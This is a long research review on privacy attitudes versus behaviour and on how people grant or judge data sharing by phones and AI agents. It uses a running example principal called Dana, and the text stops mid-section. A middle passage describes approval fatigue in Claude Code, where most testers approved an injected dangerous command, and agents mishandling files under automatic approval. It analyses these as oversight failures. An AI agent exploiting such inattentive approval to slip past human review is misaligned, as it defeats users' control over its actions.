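*The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) traces the term "privacy paradox" to a 2007 article by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne. They asked people which personal details they would disclose, and some weeks later had market researchers request those details. People disclosed more than they had said they would. The comparison is unusually direct because both the question and the request concerned specific pieces of information.

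Most of the other well-known studies compare behaviour with a much vaguer statement. In a German experiment by Alastair Beresford, Dorothea Kübler and Sören Preibusch, people could buy a DVD from either of two otherwise identical stores. One store asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income. The other asked only for a year of birth and a favourite colour, but charged a euro more. Although 95% of participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information, nearly all chose the cheaper store. Cofone (2026) notes in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* that participants showed no preference between the stores even when the prices were equal, so many of them revealed their income when keeping it private would not have cost more.

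In a survey by Alessandro Acquisti and Jens Grossklags, 87.5% of people who were highly concerned about companies collecting details such as their name and address said they had signed up for a loyalty card under their real identity. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler asked how intrusive it was for an email service to analyse the content of messages automatically, and the average answer was 7.63 out of 10. Only about 35% of respondents said they would pay for a service that didn't do this, and the median amount among them was $15 a year. These answers are consistent, since someone can find a practice intrusive and still refuse to pay to stop it, perhaps because they think nobody should have to.

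In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026, first circulated in 2017), Athey, Catalini and colleagues built an experiment into a digital wallet launch for thousands of MIT students. They randomised the order of the featured wallets, and the order affected which one students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. Giving students more information about the privacy trade-offs did not make their choices more consistent with those preferences. Small incentives sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy.

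Students' willingness to give up a friend's privacy for a small reward is poor evidence of what is appropriate, because it shows how much they want the reward but not whether the friend would accept the trade. An agent trained on such choices would learn to trade away other people's information.

### Concern still predicts something

Cofone describes shopping simulations in which people with high and low privacy concern disclosed the same amount. But in *Disentangling the paradox of the privacy paradox on social media* (2026), Wang, Dienlin and Miriam Metzger surveyed 1,398 American adults who use social media, asking separately about privacy from other people and from institutions. In both cases, people who were more concerned did more to manage their privacy, which gives developers a reason not to ignore what people say about their concern.

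This relationship was stronger among respondents who were more cynical about privacy, although Wang and Dienlin had expected cynicism to weaken it. For privacy from institutions, it was also stronger among people who saw greater benefits in social media. Earlier work cited by Wang and Dienlin, including a 2017 meta-analysis by Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, also found a positive relationship.

The 2026 survey measured both concern and behaviour with one questionnaire, so people who like to think of themselves as careful may have reported more of each. Even if the correlation is real, the gap that Norberg and her colleagues found could still exist, because concerned and unconcerned people might both disclose more than they say they would.

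Survey answers would then be wrong about how much people disclose but right about how concern affects disclosure, much as in the Mannheim experiment with misdirected emails. An agent that knew Dana was concerned about privacy would be right to treat her differently from an unconcerned principal, but it could still misjudge which details she would share.

### Do choices reveal the real preference?

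Some legal scholars and economists think that what people choose should take precedence over what they say. Solove quotes the law professor James Cooper, who argues that surveys show only that privacy has some value, as most things do. Cooper says policymakers need to know how willing people are to exchange personal data for other things they want. The economist Caleb Fuller adds that people express a greater demand for privacy when they don't have to consider what they would give up for it.

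This criticism also applies to annotators, who don't lose the discount when they call a disclosure unacceptable. The DVD experiment with equal prices strengthens the argument, because buyers who cared about keeping their income private could have done so without paying more.

However, the same person's choices can imply very different values for privacy. Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein found that people would pay about $5 a month for privacy but demanded $80 a month to give it up. Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein found that people asked for 5.47 times as much to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private, compared with a typical ratio of 2.92 for other goods. If Dana refuses to pay $10 a month for a private email service but also refuses $50 a month to let a company read her email, an agent might conclude from the first choice that she values her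 privacy at less than $10, but would have to conclude from the second that she values it at more than $50.

The effort needed to choose a privacy option also affects what people choose. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment that randomised cookie consent banners, found that users accepted all cookies more than half of the time when the design did not push them either way. It also found that putting some options behind extra clicks shifted many users towards the options that were easier to reach. Many users closed the banner without choosing.

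One interpretation is that people have stable preferences that awkward designs distort, so better designs would bring behaviour closer to what people want. But the situation may also help create the preference. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein write that the answer to what privacy is worth depends "not just on whom, but how, you ask." If they are right, Dana has no exact price for her email that a better experiment could uncover. A vignette and a real checkout page would both shape her answer. The developer then has to decide which situation should count, for example one in which refusing is as easy as accepting.

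Solove argues that there is no paradox, because people who say they value privacy are making a general statement, while people who disclose data are deciding about the risk of sharing particular data in a particular context. Dana can think privacy is essential to a free society and still give a florist her address. She also keeps most of her privacy, because the florist is allowed to use the address to deliver flowers but not to publish it.

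Solove also denies that failing to protect one's privacy is a sign of indifference. Thousands of organisations may combine and analyse a person's data over many years, and nobody can learn enough to judge all the risks. Reading every policy and changing every setting would take endless time, so giving up is a reasonable response.

Solove's distinction explains why a worried person might have a loyalty card. It does less to explain the experiment by Norberg and her colleagues, in which people wrongly predicted whether they would disclose particular information. Solove could reply that answering a questionnaire and responding to a market researcher are different contexts, but so are judging a scenario and having an agent act. His reply would therefore also weaken the case for training on scenario judgments.

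### Temptation, uncertainty or hassle

Cofone tested two explanations for why people give up information they want to protect. They may intend to be careful but give in to an immediate reward, or they may be uncertain what will happen to their data. Either can make people reverse their plans, so a reversal alone doesn't prove a lack of self-control.

He illustrates this with money. Someone may prefer $100 now to $150 in a year, but prefer the $150 if both payments are delayed by three months. Suppose this person thinks there is a 40% chance that the company promising the money will go bankrupt within weeks. The $150 is then worth 0.6 × $150 = $90, which is less than $100 now. After the delay, both payments depend on the company's survival, so they are worth $60 and $90, and the person has reason to switch to the $150 without any change in temptation. In a privacy decision, someone might have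 to spend ten minutes changing settings now to avoid a harm that may never happen.

In the experiment, 357 people in the United States chose between two Starbucks vouchers. The $7 voucher required them to let a promotional website publish their name and favourite Starbucks drink, and the $5 voucher did not. They could choose immediately or wait a week for an email with more information about the website. Everyone received their voucher at the same time, regardless of when they chose.

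Cofone reasoned that people who expected to be tempted would pay to commit early to the private voucher, while people who were uncertain would pay to wait for more information. One group therefore received a dollar less on either voucher if they waited, and another received a dollar less if they chose immediately.

| | Private voucher, immediately | Voucher with publication, immediately | Decided later |
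|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting cost $1 (118 people) | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Choosing immediately cost $1 (120 people) | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone concludes that uncertainty matters more than temptation, mainly because charging for an immediate choice changed far more decisions than charging for a delay. The data only weakly support this conclusion. Only 14% paid to wait and 10% paid to commit to the private voucher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The large shift in the last row has a simpler explanation, since anyone who wanted a bigger voucher had a reason to wait. When waiting was free, 78% of participants still chose immediately, although they could have waited and learned more about where their name would appear. Cofone suggests that some of them wanted to get the decision over with.

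The last row supports that suggestion. Thirty-five people immediately took a $6 voucher and let the website publish their details, although they could have had $7 on the same terms by answering an email a week later. They were not protecting themselves from temptation, because they chose the tempting option. Some may have misunderstood the offer or doubted that the email would come, but many probably gave up the extra dollar to avoid making another decision. If hassle matters that much, it may also explain some of the behaviour that researchers attribute to uncertainty or weak self-control.

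The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that people place almost no value on privacy. In the group with no charge, 93 people chose immediately, and 30 of them gave up $2 to keep their name and favourite drink off a website, even though publishing these details was unlikely to harm them. The survey collected demographic details but not attitudes to privacy, so it is unknown whether these 30 people would also have expressed more concern about it.

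### Asking about particular uses of information

People who answer a general question about privacy have to imagine the information, the recipient and the purpose. According to Cofone's summary, Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Measuring Privacy* (2016) that such questions are too ambiguous to produce informative answers because they leave out the context. Their factorial surveys instead ask about particular flows of information.

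Asked specific questions, a respondent can approve of a florist using Dana's address for a delivery and disapprove of the florist selling it to an advertiser. In a general survey, the same person might say they were very concerned about privacy, which would make their order look careless even though they object to the sale and not to the delivery. Martin and Nissenbaum also found that people consider it inappropriate to use voting records in hiring decisions, even where the records are public.

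Kirsten Martin later challenged the assumption that people who disclose information give up their expectations about what happens to it. She compared them to employees who oppose discrimination but work for companies that discriminate, since working there doesn't prove that they approve of discrimination.

To test the assumption, she ran four vignette surveys in which respondents rated how much they trusted each of 40 invented websites, on a scale from −100 to 100. Every website had already collected the user's information, and the descriptions varied what happened to it next. Using the information to improve the site raised trust by about 14 points compared with using it to place an advertisement. Selling it to a company that combines data from many sources lowered trust by nearly 50 points, about as much as a hacker downloading it did. When a description could include both events, the hacker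 lowered trust by 37 points and the sale by 31.

These large effects contrast with the survey of ChatGPT users, in which the recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference. One reason may be that Kirsten Martin put the sale in a separate sentence at the end of a short description, where respondents would easily notice it. They also rated trust, which is not quite the same as appropriateness. Someone may distrust a website that sells data while accepting that most websites do so. Martin's survey took 10 to 12 minutes, which leaves at most 18 seconds for each website.

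Kirsten Martin also ran an experiment with real money, which Solove lists among the studies that count against the paradox. Participants could keep 30 cents or pass it to a partner, described as a website whose designer had programmed its decisions. If they passed it, the money tripled, and the partner either split the 90 cents equally or kept everything. When the website showed advertisements without tracking its users, 73% of participants passed the money, compared with 64% when it sold access to its users' behaviour through an advertising network.

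The nine-percentage-point difference is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 18 points. The experiment shows that people may respond to a company's privacy practices even when doing so could cost them money. But participants' own personal information was not at stake, and they may have treated the tracking as a sign that the partner would also keep the 90 cents.

Specific vignettes therefore avoid the mistake of comparing a general attitude with one disclosure. But neither Martin's surveys nor her experiment shows whether people who reject a particular use of information would still reject it if their own discount depended on it. Norberg and her colleagues asked about particular details, and people still disclosed more than they had said they would. A developer could include the trade-off in the vignette, for example by saying that the agent saves Dana $5 if it gives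 the store her date of birth. Annotators would then have to consider the cost of withholding it, but they wouldn't lose the $5 themselves.

### When a stated norm and a disclosure conflict

Suppose Dana says that a store shouldn't ask for her date of birth unless it needs to check her age, but her browser history shows that she has typed it into a dozen order forms. Her agent is now ordering a lamp, and the form has a date-of-birth field.

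The history is good evidence of what Dana does, but it is evidence of a norm only if she thought those disclosures were appropriate, and she may not have thought about it. Perhaps the form required a date, or the option to skip it was on another page. An agent can look for that option or find another store in seconds, so it has less reason to imitate disclosures that Dana made only to save effort.

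Delegation may help people follow the privacy norms they state. *Designing Consent* estimates that consumers would gain more from setting their cookie preferences once, in the browser, than from better-designed banners on each website, because they would no longer have to spend time repeating the same decision. An agent could similarly apply Dana's rule about her date of birth.

The DVD experiment could be adapted to test this. Some participants would buy the DVD themselves, and others would first tell an agent which personal details it could disclose. If the prices were equal and only the participants with agents avoided the store that asked for their income, the other buyers probably disclosed theirs to save effort or because they weren't paying attention. If the participants with agents didn't care either, an agent that avoided that store would be following a norm that made no difference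 to them.

Dana still faces a trade-off when an agent shops for her. If one store charges a euro less but requires her information, the agent can save her the euro only by disclosing it. She may reasonably want the saving even if she thinks stores shouldn't make such offers. Because the money and the information are both hers, a deliberate choice she made with a clear understanding of the terms should count for more than her general rule. If the store asks for a friend's details instead, the agent should follow the rule, because Dana can't accept the offer on the friend's behalf.

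The agent may also know no more than Dana about what the store will do with her date of birth, though sometimes it can find out. Suppose disclosing it brings a $5 discount, checking the store first costs $1 in time and effort if the agent then goes ahead, and there is a 5% chance that the store will misuse the information. If misuse would cost Dana *h* dollars, disclosing immediately is worth 5 − 0.05*h* dollars. Checking first and disclosing only if the store is safe is worth 0.95 × $4 = $3.80, so the check is worthwhile if misuse would cost her more than $24.

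This calculation is valid only if a check would reveal the misuse. Often it won't, because the store may not know who will buy its customer records in three years. The agent then has to weigh a guaranteed $5 against a harm that nobody can estimate. Dana had the same problem when she filled in the forms herself.

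## Permission decisions: phones in daily use and a simulated AI assistant

Dana's order forms record what she disclosed, but not whether she would have refused if refusing had been easy. Researchers who study phones can ask about this. Apps constantly request the owner's location, messages and other data from the phone's operating system, which can log every request. Soon after some of these requests, researchers can ask the owner whether she would have refused them if she could. Unlike an annotator reading a vignette, she is judging a real request for her own data.

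### Asking owners about real requests

For *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) lent modified Android phones to 36 people, who used them as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests and occasionally took a screenshot when an app asked for sensitive data. At the end of the week, participants looked at their own screenshots, learned what the app had accessed at that moment, and said whether they would have prevented it. They would have blocked 35% of 423 requests. In about half of these cases, the request seemed unrelated to the app's purpose, such as an alarm clock requesting the participant's location.

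Participants wanted to block 29% of requests from apps they could see running, but 43% of requests from apps running invisibly. A vignette writer could easily omit whether the app is visible, as in "A weather app reads your location." Three quarters of all logged requests came from apps running invisibly.

Participants also completed two standard questionnaires about privacy concern. Their scores did not detectably predict how much they wanted to block, although with 36 people the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

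The screenshots helped people remember, but some of the events were days old. In a larger study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) used experience sampling, which means asking people during ordinary life about what is happening to them. About once a day, the phone displayed a request that had just occurred, and the owner said whether they would have allowed it. Over an average of 32 days, 131 people answered 4,224 of these questions and wanted to deny 60% of the requests.

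### When the first answer becomes a rule

At the time, Android and iOS asked the owner only the first time an app requested a type of data, then applied that answer to every later request. Wijesekera and colleagues could test this policy because many owners had answered about the same app and type of data more than once. For the median participant, the first answer was wrong about 15% of the time. At roughly one sensitive request every six seconds, that would mean about 2,000 wrong decisions a day on each phone.

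The median does not show the large difference between two groups of participants. For the 53% who allowed nearly everything or denied nearly everything, the first answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 64% for the others, who varied their answers with the circumstances.

Other people's answers did not help much with the second group either. A model trained only on the other 130 participants' answers was right 56% of the time for people who varied their answers, little better than chance. Annotators' judgments are also other people's answers, so they may work well for principals with a simple policy and badly for those who care about context.

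Once the model also had a person's own answers to 12 questions, it reached 96.8% across all participants. But the wording of the question made clear that a refusal had no effect. The app got the data anyway, so participants could refuse everything without losing a map or a weather forecast, whereas the easiest response in the Swiss survey was to accept every applicant. Wijesekera and colleagues expected many of the people who refused everything to become more selective if their refusals counted.

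### What happened when refusals counted

The group tested this in a third study, *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* (Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues, 2018), by giving 37 people phones that enforced their permission decisions. To keep apps from crashing, the phones usually sent denied apps harmless substitute data. An app denied the microphone, for example, received a recording of whale song.

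| | 36 people | 131 people | 37 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they answered | End of the week, with screenshots | Just after the request | During use |
| Refusals took effect | No | No | Yes |
| Requests refused | 35% | 60% | 24% |
| Later answers that contradicted the first (median) | Not measured | 15% | 20% |

Real consequences probably explain some of the fall from 60% to 24%, but these studies don't establish how much. The first two studies differ by 25 points although refusals had no effect in either. Participants were recruited from different places (a university panel in the 131-person study, Craigslist in the other two), and the permission questions covered different mixes of data. More than half of the questions in the largest study concerned Wi-Fi information, which can reveal where a phone is.

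Enforcement did not make people's answers more uniform, since the first answer still differed from later ones in a fifth of cases. One reason may be that nearly a third of participants had not known that an answer to a normal Android prompt also applies to later requests. They thought they were allowing one use or one session. It would be the same mistake for an agent to treat Dana's "yes" on Monday as a rule for the rest of the year, as the phone does with an answer to a prompt.

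The researchers' model again did better than the first-answer rule. An offline version matched 95% of the median participant's answers, compared with 80% for the rule. Most of the model's accuracy came from predicting approvals. People refused only 24% of requests, so a phone that allowed everything would be right about 76% of the time. For refusals alone, the model's F-score was 0.51, compared with 0.45 for the rule. The F-score has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the refusals and rarely predicts one wrongly.

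### How close this comes to a benchmark for agents

These studies have most of what a benchmark for agents would need. The requests were real, the data belonged to the person answering, and the log recorded the circumstances without relying on anyone's memory. Each person answered about many requests, so the researchers could check predictions about individuals, which was impossible with secret ballots. An equivalent benchmark for agents would log what an agent sent on each principal's behalf and ask the principal about a sample of those messages.

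However, the phone studies supply only half of the comparison needed for validation. Nobody asked the owners before the week began to judge a written description of, for example, an alarm clock app reading their location, so the results cannot show how well such a judgment would have predicted the later one. The owners also said what they would have allowed, which is a preference rather than a norm.

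Even an owner asked about a real event may not understand it without help. In the 36-person study, participants first had to guess from the screenshot which of five kinds of access had occurred. They guessed correctly for only 24% of the requests they went on to block and 44% of those they would have allowed. Their judgments therefore depended on information the researchers supplied. Dana would similarly need to see what her agent had told Martin before she could judge it.

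### Training an assistant that does not exist

Studies of AI assistants have mostly had to invent the permission requests. Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 Americans through the survey platform Prolific for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), and built a website meant to feel like training a future personal assistant. A participant might read that the assistant had to retrieve last year's tax details, then decide whether it could give the tax tool their Social Security number. Participants chose from four answers: always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, and never share.

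Each participant answered 20 permission questions, most of them covering several types of data. In five of the 20, the assistant also asked for data that the task did not require. The session took about 18 minutes.

Wu's team deliberately made participants think about privacy. They began by asking how important it was, and with every permission question they warned that the assistant or its tools might collect too much data. They reasoned that people would be this careful when training a real assistant. In the first phone study, by contrast, the researchers avoided mentioning privacy during the week so that participants would behave normally. Wu's participants may therefore have refused more often than they would in daily life, which makes the overall refusal rate less trustworthy than the differences between types of data.

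Those differences were large. When the task needed the data, participants chose "always share" 56% of the time for entertainment and 22% for finance.

### Sharing too much and too little

Wu and colleagues compared participants' answers with a list of the data each tool needed. They counted sharing unnecessary data as over-permissioning and withholding necessary data as under-permissioning. Only 3% of participants never over-permissioned, and 9% never under-permissioned. Nobody gave the expected answer every time, and fewer than a fifth did so for at least 90% of the data types they saw.

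Participants shared their workspace's name in 89% of the cases where the task didn't require it, and withheld a child's name in 65% of the cases where it did. But the standard for these choices is what the tool needs to do its job. That standard counts a parent as making an error if they would rather not book through an assistant than give it a child's name, even though the refusal accurately reflects what they want. Wu and colleagues describe many of these refusals as deliberate.

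Oversharing is also hard to interpret. Before deciding on permissions, participants marked which data they thought the assistant would need. When they wrongly believed something was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time, which looks like a simple misunderstanding. But they also shared 38% of the data they had correctly marked as unnecessary. Perhaps they considered it harmless, or trusted the assistant's request over their own judgment.

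The assistant's mistakes made people more cautious. The share of participants who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% when the assistant asked only for necessary data to 79% when it also asked for unnecessary data. The share who chose "always share" at least once fell from 83% to 74%. This fall may be partly an artefact, because participants saw only five questions with mistakes and fifteen without, and so had fewer chances to choose "always share". Having fewer chances can't explain the rise in "never share", because it would have lowered that share too.

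This matters for training data because most vignettes describe an agent that works properly. A person who has seen an agent mistakenly ask for their passport number to book a domestic flight may answer differently the next day.

### Predicting the next answer

Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict each participant's decisions. A language model received the person's age group, education, attitudes to AI and privacy, and earlier answers. It also received suggestions from a second model that looked for participants with similar answers. With the person's full history of answers, the two models together predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly.

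| Earlier queries available from the same person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% |
| 3–12 | 83.7% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% |

The first few answers helped most, adding 10.8 points, but from a low starting point. Participants had approved 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the dataset, so a program that always answered "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the model with no history. The model was still more useful, because it identified about 69% of the refusals and the program would have identified none.

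When the researchers kept only the model's most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of decisions. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would decide 259, get about 15 of them wrong, and leave the other 741 to the user. If it decided all 1,000, it would make about 149 mistakes.

Even these figures cover only the easier part of the problem, because Wu and colleagues trained and tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers. When the data were necessary, about 45% of answers were "always" or "never", and in the other 55% people wanted the assistant to ask again next time. A model that left that 55% to the user would confidently decide only about one request in nine.

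Accuracy also varied with the type of data. It reached 100% for fitness goals and hobbies, but only 59% for payment details and 64% for employment details, where participants disagreed with each other most. For payment details, the model refused 87.5% of the requests that participants would have approved.

### Consistency is not validity

Wu and colleagues divided the questions into five parts, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every part. This prevents the model from scoring well by memorising the answers. But the test answers came from the same people as the training answers, on the same website, in the same 18 minutes and under the same warnings. The 85.1% therefore measures consistency, meaning how well some of a person's answers in the simulation predict the rest. Validity in use depends on whether those answers match what the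 person would want from a real assistant handling their own data.

Suppose the model matches a person's simulated answer with probability *a*, and the simulated answer matches what they would decide in use with probability *v*. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model is right in use when both match or when both fail:

accuracy in use = *av* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *v*)

Nobody has measured *v* for this assistant, but with *a* at 0.851, accuracy in use would be 71% if *v* were 0.8 and 57% if it were 0.6. Even a model that predicted the simulated answers perfectly (*a* = 1) would be right in use only as often as the answers themselves, so better prediction cannot make up for invalid answers.

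Careless answers can even raise the model's measured accuracy. Someone who clicks "always share" twenty times without reading is perfectly predictable. For 12.7% of Wu's participants, the model predicted every answer correctly. Many of them may have had uniform preferences, as some phone owners seemed to, but the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them from people who wanted to finish quickly.

The phone studies have a weaker version of the same problem, because they too scored their models against further answers to prompts. But those answers concerned real requests over days or weeks, and in the last study they had consequences, so a model's agreement with them is better evidence about daily use. Wu and colleagues could run a similar test by giving some of their participants a working assistant for a month, asking about a few real requests each week, and checking how many answers their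 model had predicted.

### Why frequent approval is weak evidence

Deployed agents already produce many real permission decisions, but these may not replace such a study, because approving a request doesn't necessarily show that a person considers the action acceptable. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has traditionally asked its users before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. A developer who treated approval as evidence of acceptability could conclude that the agent rarely needs to ask.

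Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. But a person who approves everything without reading would have nearly the same approval rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that after many prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic tested for this with 1,053 paid testers doing a coding task. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may be due to which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner.

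The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in showing that manual review works badly, because it published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if real users caught several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, most would still get through.

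The testers' figures show how little an approval reveals. Suppose 5% of commands are dangerous and users approve every safe one. If they catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the probability that an approved command is dangerous is

(0.05 × 0.864) / (0.05 × 0.864 + 0.95) = 4.3%

The approval has lowered the probability from 5% to 4.3%. After 50 prompts, when users catch only 5%, it lowers it to 4.8%.

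Training on such approvals could be harmful. In the earlier example, Dana's agent could act without asking if at least 90% of principals would approve. Among testers who had seen 50 prompts, about 95% approved the dangerous command, so an agent that took their clicks as judgments would run it without asking.

The same users, however, reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. They often reject a plan just because they want a better one, so this figure doesn't measure how often they object to what the agent may do. It does suggest that users have opinions that the 97% figure doesn't reflect, and that they express them when they are asked once, at a natural pause, about something they can evaluate.

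Many prompts are also hard to evaluate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and links 105 of them to problems with user review. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effects. For instance, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often uninformed approval is harmless.

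Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Others avoid the prompts entirely. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. The 97% figure excludes everything the agent does in those sessions. Switching off the checks is a real choice with real consequences, but people may make it only because they dislike interruptions.

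Short simulations are unlikely to reveal any of this. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions in about 15 minutes, after reading a request to answer carefully. Wu's participants answered 20 questions. Answers from both studies may reflect what people want more accurately than the clicks they make after hundreds of prompts in a working week, but they may not predict those clicks well.

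The phone researchers limited fatigue by asking rarely, about once a day in the largest study and four times a day when refusals took effect. An agent could also ask rarely, but if it chose messages at random, most of its questions would be about routine ones. If Dana's agent sends 200 messages a month, two of them mention her health, and it asks about 30 at random, it will ask about 0.3 health messages a month on average. It could instead always ask about those two and choose the other 28 at random from the remaining 198. To estimate how often Dana approves overall, the developer would count each of the 28 answers about seven times (198/28) and each health answer once.

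## When an AI agent does the sharing: judging, reviewing and using

An agent that writes messages makes finer choices about sharing than a phone owner answering a permission prompt, who allows or refuses a whole type of data. The agent can mention an illness vaguely or in detail, and with or without a name. Researchers have studied these choices by having people judge written messages, review an agent's draft, and work with an agent that acts for them.

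### Nine versions of one disclosure

*It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 60 scenarios from *PrivacyLens*, a collection of more than 500 situations in which someone breaks an accepted privacy norm by passing on information. In one, a person messages a mutual friend about the new routine of a friend who survived domestic violence.

For each scenario, a language model wrote nine messages that combined three levels of detail with three levels of identification. In this example, the vaguest messages mention only that someone is settling into a healthier routine. More detailed ones mention jogging, a support meeting and therapy, and the most detailed also give the locations of the jogging and the meeting. At each level of detail, one message refers to the person as "a friend of mine", one as "our close friend" and one as "Emily".

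The 169 American participants each judged about ten scenarios, answering yes or no to all nine messages. Random assignment determined whether a participant answered as the sender, the recipient or the subject, and whether a person or an AI assistant sent the messages. Participants were asked whether they would feel comfortable with each message, so their answers record preferences more than norms.

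*CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) released participants' answers as a dataset for training and testing models. Participants accepted 74% of the vaguest anonymous messages and 29% of the most detailed ones with a name. They rejected all nine messages only 13% of the time, although every scenario came from a list of norm violations. They may still have agreed with the norms, since a remark about an unnamed friend's healthier routine hardly breaks one. But an agent that treated the whole topic as forbidden would withhold messages that most of these people accepted.

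The study probably overestimates how much people notice such differences. Its messages had the detail and the identifiers highlighted, and participants were told to judge those and ignore the style. Dana would have to spot the word "oncology" in an ordinary draft without that help.

### How the answers depended on role

Senders, recipients and subjects did not differ detectably in how many messages they accepted overall, but they reacted differently to particular features. When the message was about someone else, including a name reduced acceptance more among senders than among recipients. In Guo and colleagues' regression, when a person does the sending, the odds of accepting a named message are about one-ninth of the odds of accepting an anonymous one for senders, and about one-quarter for recipients. If both groups accepted 70% of the anonymous messages, senders would accept 21% of the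 named ones and recipients 36%. When senders shared their own news, extra detail bothered them more than it bothered recipients.

People who imagined being the subject answered much like senders. This helps a developer whose annotators take the sender's side, but the data are compatible with a difference of about ten points in either direction. These participants were also imagining a stranger's trauma as their own. Many annotation tasks don't assign a role, so annotators have to choose one, and the developer cannot tell which point of view each answer came from.

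### What changed when an agent did the sending

Giving the message to an agent had no detectable effect on overall acceptance, but it changed which messages people accepted. When senders imagined sharing their own news themselves, adding their name made no detectable difference. When their agent did it, a name divided the odds of acceptance by about 3.4. Recipients also reacted to the agent, as the differences in their acceptance rates show:

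| Change in recipients' acceptance when an agent sends the message | Sender's own news | Someone else's news |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a name | −28 to −30 points | −13 to −15 points |
| Anonymous, moderately detailed | No significant change | +16 points |
| Anonymous, very detailed | No significant change | +14 points |

The shift away from names may reflect caution about privacy, but there are other possible explanations. Participants in the AI group read that the assistant would share the information "automatically", so they may have objected to the lack of a final check. They might have answered differently about an agent that showed them the draft first. Some named messages also began in the sender's voice, as in "Jane here". A recipient could find it dishonest for software to write that, regardless of what else the message disclosed.

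The rise for anonymous details is harder to explain. Perhaps details about a third person seem like gossip from a friend but more like information from a program.

These effects are also less certain than the small p-values suggest. Each of the six combinations of role and sender had only about 28 participants. The regressions accounted for differences in how many messages participants accepted, but not in how much they cared about names. A few participants in the AI group who strongly disliked names could therefore account for part of the result.

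The first version of the paper reported that senders and recipients agreed less among themselves when an agent did the sending. The abstract of the 2026 revision does not repeat this finding. The shift in acceptance could by itself explain the lower agreement. If 80% of people accept a message, two people chosen at random give the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If 60% accept it, that figure falls to 52%, even if nobody has become less sure of what is appropriate.

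If the shifts are real, a developer cannot safely reuse labels from scenarios about human senders. For messages about other people, overall approval would be much the same in both sets of labels, but a model trained on the human version would get the effects of particular attributes wrong. It would be too permissive about names and, where recipients are concerned, too strict about anonymous detail. Writing "Dana's agent" instead of "Dana" in each item takes no extra work, but it shows only how people imagine an agent, since none of the participants used one.

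### Other people's answers and one's own

Two participants who judged the same scenario in the same role, with the same kind of sender, gave matching answers to only 59% of the messages, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. One participant's answers to two different scenarios matched 64% of the time. A participant's answers to a different scenario therefore predicted their judgments slightly better than another participant's answers to the same scenario did.

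A general questionnaire about the need for privacy helped predict how participants responded to one feature, whether a message named the person it was about. When messages were about other people, participants with a high need for privacy accepted about 15% of those that gave a name, compared with 25% among participants with a low need. The two groups accepted almost the same share of anonymous messages. Participants' attitudes to AI made no detectable difference, even when an agent sent the message.

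Guo and colleagues used the dataset to test whether language models could learn individual boundaries from examples. After seeing one person's answers to six scenarios, GPT-5.4, the best of 12 models, correctly predicted 72% of that person's answers to a new scenario. Always answering "yes" would be right about half the time. GPT-5.4 still reached about 69% when the examples showed only the levels of detail and identification, without the text of the scenarios. It apparently learned mostly how much detail and identification a person tolerates, rather than what they think of particular recipients or topics.

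With more examples, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly predicted both acceptance and refusal less often. For most of the other models, one of these errors fell less than the other, or even rose, on at least some kinds of message. A developer who looked only at accuracy could therefore miss that a personalised agent had started to disclose more than its principal wanted. As with the simulated permission assistant, these figures measure only consistency within one survey.

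### Reviewing an agent's draft

A person who reviews a draft has to notice a disclosure before judging it. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested this with 300 Americans and six *PrivacyLens* scenarios. Participants received invented notes, messages and calendar entries and wrote a reply or post. They then read an agent's version and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's, or thought both looked good. In one scenario, the agent's Slack update to colleagues mentioned the user's financial hardship.

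Participants made their choice before the survey mentioned privacy. They then saw a list of the sensitive items in the agent's draft, with whom each item affected and who would receive it, and rated how harmful each disclosure would be. Zhang and colleagues treated these ratings as the participants' real privacy preferences.

The participants fell into six patterns, apart from four people who fitted none:

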